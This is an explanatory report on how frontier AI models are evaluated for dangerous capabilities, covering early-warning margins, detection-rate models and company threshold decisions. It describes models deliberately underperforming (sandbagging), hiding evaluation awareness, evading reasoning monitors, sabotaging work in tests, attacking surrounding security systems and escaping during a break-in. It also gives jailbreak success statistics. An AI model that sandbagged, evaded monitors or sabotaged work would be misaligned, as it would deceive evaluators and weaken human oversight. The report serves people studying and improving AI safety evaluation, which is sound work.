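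*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a fall in how often a model mentions tests is ambiguous. The model may recognise fewer tests, or it may have stopped writing about them. Asking the model afterwards whether it recognised a test isn't conclusive either, because the question may prompt a thought it hadn't had. The rate doesn't always fall, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

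A better method would be to use the model's internal activity to detect whether it recognizes a test. To find out whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried three families of tools for reading its internal activity. None consistently predicted the sign better than chance.

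They regard this as an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues. Under the same instructions, the model added the sign to 99.7 percent of its answers in a multiple-choice exam, but to at most 5 percent of its answers to two well-known sets of harmful requests. It had mainly learned to signal that a question looked like an exam question, so the experiment provides less evidence about how well the model recognizes the tests that matter most for safety.

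### Models that underperform on purpose

If a model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, its low score gives false reassurance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this by having one team prepare five models and an opposing team work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

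With 160 hours of work, the second team correctly classified one of the five models. It missed one of the underperformers and wrongly labeled all three honest models as underperformers. When the rules allowed it to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than random guessing would get on average. The underperformers were hard to spot because they imitated the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

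Training was much better at restoring performance than at detecting which models were deliberately underperforming. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every deliberately underperforming model regained its full performance. Other models sometimes improved as well, so the method wrongly flagged some of them. But an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to tell the two groups apart. She can train every model on a few correct answers and use the higher score.

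This remedy needs an example from the same test, because training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms strategically. They also note that they used only tests with clear right answers.

Later models seem better at hiding deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests undetected. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring.

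These experiments show that models can underperform undetected. They don't show how often models do so without being trained or told to, which is much harder to measure because successful underperformance goes unnoticed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is "pretty strong evidence" against the idea that current models game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal beyond them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher also quoted by NPR, was more pessimistic. He thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

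### What a careful evaluator reports

A score means little unless readers know how hard the evaluators tried to raise it. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main paper on time horizons, did less for the others, and treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the score at each budget, describe the rules for repeated attempts, and compare models only at equal budgets. AISI is also trying to define the smallest informative budget by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows.

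The report should also name what the evaluators left out. In April 2026, for example, AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and that AISI expected further gains with more tokens. Evaluators also commonly leave out further training, help from a skilled person, and tools they lack the time to build, as often happens when a company gives them only days.

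The wording of the conclusion can then match the work behind it.

| Result | Main thing left untried | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds by the intended route | Harder or more realistic tasks | It can do this task under these conditions |
| The model succeeds through a loophole | The task without the loophole | It can find and use such a loophole |
| It fails, but its score was still rising at the token limit | Larger budgets | It did not succeed within this budget |
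| It fails, and its score is flat across budgets and several scaffolds | Further training, new tools | People with similar resources and methods would probably fail too |
| It also fails after training on correct examples | Methods that nobody has invented yet | Most attackers would probably fail for now, even with access to the weights |

No claim about failure holds permanently, so each needs a date and a description of the attacker the evaluators tried to match. For example, other people can check the claim that "a novice with $1,000 of computing time would probably have failed in March," and the developer can revisit it when prices fall or better tools appear. That claim is also strong enough to support a decision about novices. None of these tests could support a safety case that rests only on the claim that "the model cannot do this."

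## Leaving a margin: forecasts, warning levels and the timing of tests

If a test gives its first warning when a model reaches the capability threshold, the warning comes too late, because the dangerous model already exists and the company may need months to build the safeguards. The model may have crossed the threshold weeks earlier, just after the last round of tests, and it may be more capable than the evaluators managed to show. The company can still hold back the release, but that is expensive, and it doesn't help if someone steals the weights or if the model does harm during internal testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

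Developers therefore start to prepare safeguards when a model reaches an early-warning level, a test result set below the capability threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin. Newman and colleagues recommend "adequate" margins to allow for uncertainty. How large a margin is adequate depends on how fast models improve, how often developers test them and how long the safeguards take to prepare.

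### Google's cyber warning

Google calls its early-warning levels "alert thresholds" and its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before Google runs its tests again. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model Google develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level.

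In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of Google's critical cyber capability levels. Google defined that level as significant help with high-impact attacks that reduces the attacker's costs at least tenfold, compared with using 2024 AI tools. Its main evidence was a new set of about 50 challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The model solved 4 of the 12 challenges pitched at an experienced professional. Google thought revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. It did not publish the score that triggered the alert, so outsiders couldn't tell how wide the margin was. They also learned of the alert late, because Google had launched the model in late March without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported in April.

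Google also used the margin to save work. The March version of the model had stayed below its other alerts, so Google repeated only some of the cyber tests on the May version and inferred that the rest were unnecessary. An alert set too high would therefore fail to start the preparations and also give the company a reason to skip tests.

By November, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the earlier Gemini 2.5 models a score of 6 out of 12 instead of 4. The difference may reflect a stronger version or more attempts, since a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds once in 10 to 200 attempts. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was above the alert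 level but below the critical level.

However, Google had changed the critical level in the meantime, announcing in September 2025 that it had "sharpened" its definitions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The cyber level no longer mentioned a tenfold reduction in cost and instead required enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the level that the spring alert was warning about, though Google may have had good reasons for the change. The biological alert changed too. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert under the new framework, even though it did better on some of the biology tests.

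Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows the company to test more often or adjust an alert if progress makes the margin too narrow. Google can also update an alert that a model has already reached, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the first guess was too cautious, but it also gives the company a way to remove an inconvenient warning. Google may also wait until a model reaches the critical level before deciding which safeguards to use, because it cannot always predict what will be suitable. This weakens the purpose of an early warning more directly, and any safeguard chosen that late will need to be quick to build.

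In October 2026, Google reported that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical cyber level for its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google offered the model first to selected cyber defenders while it was still adjusting the safeguards for everyone else, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The alert had come about 18 months earlier, much longer than the "few months" Google had allowed for. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time came from the margin and how much from the new definition.

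### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, a company tests its models every *t* months, and the safeguards take *m* months to build. In the worst case, a model reaches the early-warning level just after a test. The company finds out *t* months later and has its safeguards ready *m* months after that. By then, ability has grown by a factor of 2 to the power (*t* + *m*)/*d*. To have the safeguards in time, the company needs:

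Early-warning level = capability threshold ÷ 2^((*t* + *m*)/*d*)

The best-known measure that grows in this way is the time horizon. The table uses three published doubling times and an invented threshold of 40 hours. It assumes that tests come every three months and that safeguards take three months.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Margin factor | Early-warning level for a 40-hour threshold |
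|---|---|---|---|
| METR, for 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 4 months | 2.8 | 14 hours |
| METR, for the period since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 10 hours |

METR published its two figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. In March it corrected a modelling choice and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, so 89 days is probably slightly too short. In May 2026, AISI estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

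A company that plans for a seven-month doubling would set its warning at 22 hours. If ability instead doubles every 89 days, models will go from 22 hours to 40 in about 11 weeks, less than the time between tests. The company could then get its first warning after a model had crossed the threshold.

The margin grows quickly when safeguards take longer to build. With *m* at seven months instead of three, about the time Anthropic needed to finish its filters, the factors become 2.7, 5.7 and 10.7. More frequent tests reduce the margin, but even with continuous testing, three months of work on safeguards would require factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0. The surest way to reduce the margin is to build the safeguards before the warning, which is possible only if the company knows roughly what they should be.

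The formula also assumes that the tests measure a model's full ability. In AISI's cyber tests, models could complete tasks about seven times as long just by having a larger token budget, and that increase is larger than any factor in the table. A company that tests with a small token budget could use up its whole margin without any improvement in the model, so it needs to lower the warning level further to allow for weak elicitation.

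Time horizon doesn't measure danger, and the software tasks it is based on have little to do with growing a virus. Before using the formula, a company would have to show that some horizon corresponds to its capability threshold, and nobody has done this convincingly for weapons. The formula also doesn't work for a score with a maximum. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, so its score cannot double. If the threshold is far above 16 hours, METR's suite has too few long tasks to show reliably when a model reaches it, though a lower warning level would still fall in the range where the test works.

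With a wide margin, the company pays for safeguards earlier and may pay for some that it never needs. If a warning comes and nothing happens for two years, people may also take the next one less seriously. The formula gives the latest safe time for a warning, given the inputs, but doesn't include these drawbacks.

### What gaps in testing do

The formula treats tests as reliable and evenly spaced along the scale of ability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when tests are unreliable and unevenly spaced.

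In this framework, danger lies on a single scale and each test is assumed to detect a particular level of it. A test never detects a level that the model hasn't reached, so there are no false alarms, but it may miss a level that the model has reached. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, which can therefore be too low but never too high. Each part of the scale has its own detection rate, which is high where there are many good tests and low where there are few.

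If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the chance that evaluators have not noticed the crossing by the time the model is *x* units past the threshold is e^(−*kx*). If *k* varies, the integral of the detection rate from the threshold to the model's true level replaces *kx*. At one unit past the threshold, the chance of not having noticed is 14 percent with a rate of 2 and 61 percent with a rate of 0.5. The estimate also settles at about 1/*k* below the model's true level, which is half a unit with a rate of 2 and two units with a rate of 0.5.

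Bova and colleagues try several arrangements on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold usually at 5. The results in the table are consistent with detection rates of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. The delay is in units of danger, and its average includes only the crossings that evaluators eventually notice.

| Arrangement of tests | Strong tests: never noticed | Strong tests: average delay | Weak tests: never noticed | Weak tests: average delay |
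|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | Almost never | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Threshold moved into the poorly tested range | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

When tests are weak, stopping testing early shortens the average delay in detecting a crossing, because evaluators miss many of the crossings they would otherwise have noticed late, and missed crossings don't count towards the average. A company that reported only how quickly it had detected past crossings could make its testing look better than it is for the same reason.

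Bova and colleagues also reverse the arrangement, so that nearly all the testing happens above level 6. The average estimate for a model whose true level is 5 is then only about 1. Evaluators watching the trend would think they had plenty of time, then get several alarming results at once. A gap between two well-tested ranges has a similar effect if the threshold falls inside it. Google's cyber tests may have had such a gap in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard single-skill challenges and none of the complete attacks. If Google had no way to score partial progress on the complete attacks, it couldn't tell how far apart the two sets were in difficulty.

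They mainly recommend dividing the budget between tests just above the current level and tests for much more severe dangers. Funding only tests near the current level leaves evaluators behind if ability grows faster than expected, and the errors accumulate because each new estimate starts from the last one. Funding only tests at the threshold leaves evaluators unable to see a model approaching it. They also advise starting early, since late starters must build more tests in less time and know less about where to aim them. When progress looks slow and steady, they suggest writing down in advance what results to expect from a new test near the threshold if the current estimate is right and if it is too low, so that a surprising result is harder to explain away.

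The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real tests are unlikely to satisfy their assumptions. They considered applying the model to published evaluations but found it hard to infer any detection rates. Two of the simplifications matter especially for a safety margin. The model assumes no false alarms, so it can't be used to tell when a margin is too wide. Its exponential formula also treats misses at different levels as independent, but if an AI system deliberately underperforms or is tested with poor tools, all the tests may miss its capabilities for the same reason. Adding more tests would then help much less than the formula predicts.

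### Whether milder forms come first

An early warning is possible only if a model shows some lesser form of a dangerous ability before it has the full one. Google calls its version of this assumption "approximate continuity". A developer's tests also have to detect the lesser form, and it has to appear long enough before the full ability for the developer to act.

The best evidence for the assumption is that aggregate measures have risen fairly smoothly. METR's time horizons, which combine results from many tasks, have closely followed an exponential trend, though people disagree about its doubling time. Models also tend to succeed occasionally before they succeed reliably. In Google's tests of AI research skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed far below human experts on average, but its best attempts sometimes beat a good human solution. An evaluator who looks at the best of many attempts may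 therefore notice an emerging ability before the average score rises much.

But a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in its parts. If 100 tasks each go from impossible to easy overnight, on 100 different dates, the average rises steadily, one point at a time. Someone who cares about one particular task, which may be the dangerous ability, gets no warning.

Real models improve unevenly. Compared with the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high on two AI research tasks and about the same on the others. It got notably better at planning DNA cloning, showed no significant change on practical virology problems, and did much worse on one test of acting without an overseer noticing. A warning level based on the average of these tests would have been a poor guide to any one of these capabilities.

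Scores on single tests can also jump. In November 2024, the best available models solved 2 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math questions. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent. This was far better than Epoch AI's team had expected so soon (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). The jump may have looked less sudden inside OpenAI, which could test unfinished versions. Outsiders see only the models a company announces, so they may get no warning of a change that the developer watched for months.

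Some jumps occur because the chances of success at each step of an attack multiply. If a model's chance at each of five steps rises steadily from 40 to 60 to 80 percent, its chance of completing the whole attack goes from 1 to 8 to 33 percent. In such cases a weaker form of the capability does appear first, but testers will see it only if they score each step.

New methods are a harder problem. Bova and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, has produced large and sudden gains in narrow fields. They also consider that danger may follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. An evaluator who extrapolates from the slow part will expect the steep part much too late. Warning signs of deception might appear and then disappear. A model that is just learning to deceive may do it only in situations that suit it, so few tests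 would detect it. A more skilled model would deceive more widely and be easier to catch, but an even more skilled one might deceive the evaluators.

The assumption is a reasonable basis for routine testing when a company makes small changes to a familiar kind of model and tests the component skills, but a poor basis for skipping tests after a change in training methods. Google also tests after an "exceptional" jump in capability, which helps if the jump shows up in something the company was already measuring.

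### How the forecasts have done

The margin formula depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and recent forecasts have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Test developers have also underestimated progress. Epoch AI did not expect the o3 result, and AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range.

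These examples are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to remember a test that models beat early than one that lasted. Google's 2025 warning may have been too early, since it allowed for a model to reach the critical level within months and Google did not find that one had. Benchmark scores also tend to rise faster than practical ability. Even so, a company that based its margin on the panel's median forecast would probably have made it too narrow. A late warning usually does more harm than an early one, so it makes sense to plan for the shortest doubling time the evidence supports and accept some false alarms.

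Developers also make forecasts from their own models. Google predicted from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, and later tests confirmed this. This is weak evidence of skill, since such a prediction is easy when models are far from the threshold. A developer can also train a series of smaller models, plot their scores against the computing power used, and extend the curve to the large model it plans to build. If all the small models score zero, there is no curve to extend. The method therefore helps least with abilities that appear only in large models, which are the ones that most need a forecast.

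Another method predicts a dangerous ability from a related benchmark. Under its 2026 framework, Google uses general benchmarks and other facts about a new version to help decide whether it needs a full set of dangerous-capability tests. Google also treats RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person several hours each, as a leading indicator of whether a model could speed up AI research as a whole. The tasks cover only a small part of a researcher's work, so, as with other easy proxies, a low score is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than a high score is that it has it. These predictions therefore become less reliable as models approach the threshold. A company may also act on the forecast alone and treat a threshold as met before a test has shown it.

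### Working back from a year of use

These measures help only if the threshold corresponds to a real danger. In his October 2024 talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, David Duvenaud described how he and a team at Anthropic tried to establish that link. He explained that the team had struggled to defend thresholds built from separate scores, because nobody could say what levels of hacking ability, planning and social skill together made a model dangerous.

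The team instead wrote four tests of sabotage, in which a model tries to steer a person towards a bad decision, insert faulty code into a project, hide its own abilities, or let harmful activity through while acting as a monitor. In the first two, an overseer looks for suspicious behaviour, much as one would in real use. The team measured what happened in single interactions, simulated hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year, and worked backwards to the score at which the whole year would become too dangerous.

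As an invented example, suppose that a model causes a disaster if it succeeds at five acts of sabotage before it is caught once. Each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, a 50 percent chance of discovery and a 20 percent chance of coming to nothing. The model then has a 37.5 percent chance of succeeding once before it is caught, and a 0.7 percent chance of succeeding five times. If a later model succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts and is caught in 20 percent, the chance of disaster rises to 24 percent. A company that would accept a 1 percent risk could set its capability threshold near the first model's scores and its early-warning level some way below them. Evaluators could estimate these rates from a few hundred interactions, without waiting for something to go wrong in a year of real use.

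The calculation assumes that the model keeps trying at the same rate and with the same skill. A more strategic model might behave well for months and make one attempt when the overseer was least likely to notice. Duvenaud mentioned Karnofsky's view that biding one's time is the hard part of a large attack, and asked whether the tests measure that part at all. In the tests, the models led people to make worse decisions, but those people also found the models somewhat more suspicious, so the danger depended on how much suspicion it would take for someone to step in. Duvenaud presented the work as a step towards thresholds that a company could defend, and said that it did not yet show exactly where to set them.

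## Deciding when the results do not settle the question

Even with clear thresholds and a wide margin, someone has to interpret the results. A model may score above the warning level on two tests and below it on three, or solve every task in a test that the evaluators no longer trust. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out a procedure for deciding what such results mean.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and gives each one an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff send the scores, with notes on anything that affects their meaning, to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory trial or tests by outsiders. The group doesn't have to follow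 the scores, because OpenAI wants the finding to reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

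The group's independence is limited because the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and can make decisions without the group. Under the procedure, alarming results also get more scrutiny than reassuring ones. If every automated score is below its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. This saves work, but a danger that the tests missed may get little scrutiny.

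### Who has to prove what

The same results can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. A company can wait to add safeguards until someone shows that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless someone shows that the model is safe enough without them.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 20 percent of safe ones. If it flags this model, the chance of danger rises to 31 percent. A company that waits for proof of danger would go ahead, because the model is still probably safe, while a company that acts unless it can rule danger out would add safeguards. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to 2.7 percent, and whether that is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

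If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed danger costs *M*, safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm costs $200 million and a missed danger costs $10 billion, the limit is about 2 percent, so the company should add safeguards even though the test did not flag the model. If a second, independent test that was equally good also did not flag it, the chance of danger would fall to 0.7 percent, and the company could do without the safeguards. By the same formula, a company that demands 95 percent certainty of danger before adding safeguards behaves as if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed danger.

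In a real case, nobody knows these numbers. But a company that declines to estimate them still has to choose a standard of proof, and that choice implies something about how it weighs the two mistakes.

Tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a rule to act unless danger can be ruled out would, taken literally, cover every model. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this by requiring stricter protection for a model that had reached a capability threshold, or that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one. This put the burden of proof on whoever claimed that the model was safe, but much depended on how "sufficiently" was interpreted.

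OpenAI's framework is closer to requiring proof of danger, because the advisory group has to find that a model has crossed a threshold. But work on safeguards begins once a model looks likely to cross one. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's suggested responses include relying on a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof in its day-to-day monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitors detect that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

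Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Constantin quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that it wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. That underestimate led OpenAI to leave out monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

### Precaution in biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter tier of protection. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed this tier. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it, but had warned that near-future models might.

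The evidence suggested danger but did not show that a novice could actually make a biological weapon. Anthropic's trial with written laboratory protocols had shown a 1.82-fold gain. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

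Anthropic describes the decision as proactive and notes that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the rule quoted above required the stricter protection for any model that the company could not place far enough below the threshold, so Anthropic may have had no choice. The company also wrote that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. That condition is easier to meet than being "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so a model just under it could lose safeguards that the rule requires.

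The precaution imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic's filters blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material and required only moderate extra computing, although they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that rate, which gives the company a chance to notice.

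OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser, run code and connect to a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company applied its "High" rating and the safeguards without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for that rating. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, had tested the model's biological abilities and tried to provoke harmful answers, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

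In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "High" risk, according to a short Bloomberg notice about its cybersecurity work (Coulton, 2025).

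NTI's praise seems fair, since a novice getting dangerous advice is much worse than a student sometimes not getting an answer. But a precautionary rating can leave outsiders knowing that the company was unsure without knowing how close the model came to the threshold. The company also has less reason to find out, because once the safeguards are in place, an expensive trial to establish whether the model crossed the threshold would change little about the release.

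In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Both findings can be true, because the model may help an expert team a great deal with known methods but very little with inventing something worse than any existing disease.

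The verdict therefore seems to have depended on whether the help extended to new weapons, which is the part of the threshold that evaluators can least safely test directly. Anthropic had treated its uncertainty about Opus 4 as a reason for more protection, but it was confident enough about Mythos 5 to put that model below the threshold. It may have had good reasons, but precaution would also have been more demanding this time, because safeguards must be much stronger to stop an expert team than to stop a novice.

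### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI took a precautionary position on whether the model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework, and replaced that position with a finding 25 days later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the precautionary position, based on preliminary tests from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI published it the day after reaching its conclusion.

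| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out "Critical" | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules; began monitoring every use in which the model acts as an agent |
| 18 August | May be "Critical" | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
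| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Meets "Critical" | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release; limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first |

OpenAI applied the part of its "Critical" definition that requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

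OpenAI started with ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100 percent at building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

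Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined several unknown flaws into an attack that, when someone opened a web page file, escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of work the threshold describes. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do it against "many" targets, since a browser and an operating system are only two types. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation and did not claim that any single result settled the question. The written threshold narrowed the disagreement but still left room for judgment, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A company that wanted a lower rating could have cited the same wording and asked for more targets.

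On the same day, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra, each with the average chance of success, would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. A skilled attacker would have a higher chance because he would choose attempts that were more likely to work than average. Either attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and account monitoring.

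OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but even zero attacks in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

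The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. OpenAI relied on its own judgment in accepting some disruption to its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

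### The standard that OpenAI had not written

The 2025 framework didn't specify what safeguards a "Critical" model would need, but OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first.

OpenAI paused some of the work, continued smaller experiments under stricter controls, and defined new requirements for isolating and monitoring its research systems. If it regards these requirements as the missing specification, it wrote the standard while its largest training run was waiting for it, which advance commitments are meant to avoid. If the requirements don't count as a specification, OpenAI's own rule called for a complete halt, but it stopped only partly. OpenAI has not explained in its announcements which reading it takes.

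On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and promised to develop the framework further. It does not seem to have published a new version by 18 November, when it next described its practices at length. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. These changes are substantial, but outsiders have to piece together the current rules from an April 2025 document and a series of later posts.

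In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the amounts of computing power named in law. OpenAI explained at publication that the new document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. The same model could therefore raise a concern under one document that has no threshold in the other.

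### What the evaluators measured and what they judged

In each of these cases, the company had real measurements, and in each of them the decision went beyond what they could show.

| Model | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | How much better people did on written protocols with the model | Whether written work predicts laboratory work, and how far below the threshold is far enough |
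| ChatGPT agent | Its results in biology tests, including some run by outsiders | Whether those results amount to "meaningful" help for a novice |
| Claude Mythos 5 | How much it helped in tests of expert-level work | Whether the help extends to weapons that nobody has made |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its benchmark scores and the attacks it built | Whether the targets represent "many" critical systems, and whether the safeguards suffice |

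An error bar describes only part of the uncertainty. If a model solves 80 percent of 100 laboratory questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs about 8 points in either direction. With 10,000 questions of the same kind, it would shrink to less than 1 point. The evaluators would then know precisely how well the model answers such questions, but they would know no more than before about whether the answers would help someone grow a virus. The interval also doesn't cover what the model might have done with tools that the evaluators didn't try.

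Experiments cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, such as whether a model's benefits are worth a 1 percent chance of a serious attack. People would still have to make that judgment even if more research showed, as it could in principle, that a test predicts laboratory success.

### What a settled science would have

Engineers who certify a bridge or an aircraft also use judgment, but their most important advantage over AI evaluators is outcome data, a record of how often things that passed the test later failed. AI evaluators have almost no such data for the worst harms, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each new model carried a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 90 percent chance of ten releases without one. If each carried a 10 percent risk, the chance would still be 35 percent.

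Replication is difficult too, because developers may replace the models before the results of a long laboratory trial appear. Another team could repeat the trial with newer models, but if the results differed, it might be unclear whether the models or the participants caused the difference. Evaluators also keep many tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

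The field has no agreed units either. Evaluators report hours of skilled work, ratios of protocol scores and percentages of attacks completed, and nobody knows how to convert any of these into a measure of danger. An aviation regulator can compare two parts by their failures per flight-hour, but there is no common scale for comparing a model that doubles protocol scores with one that completes a simulated attack.

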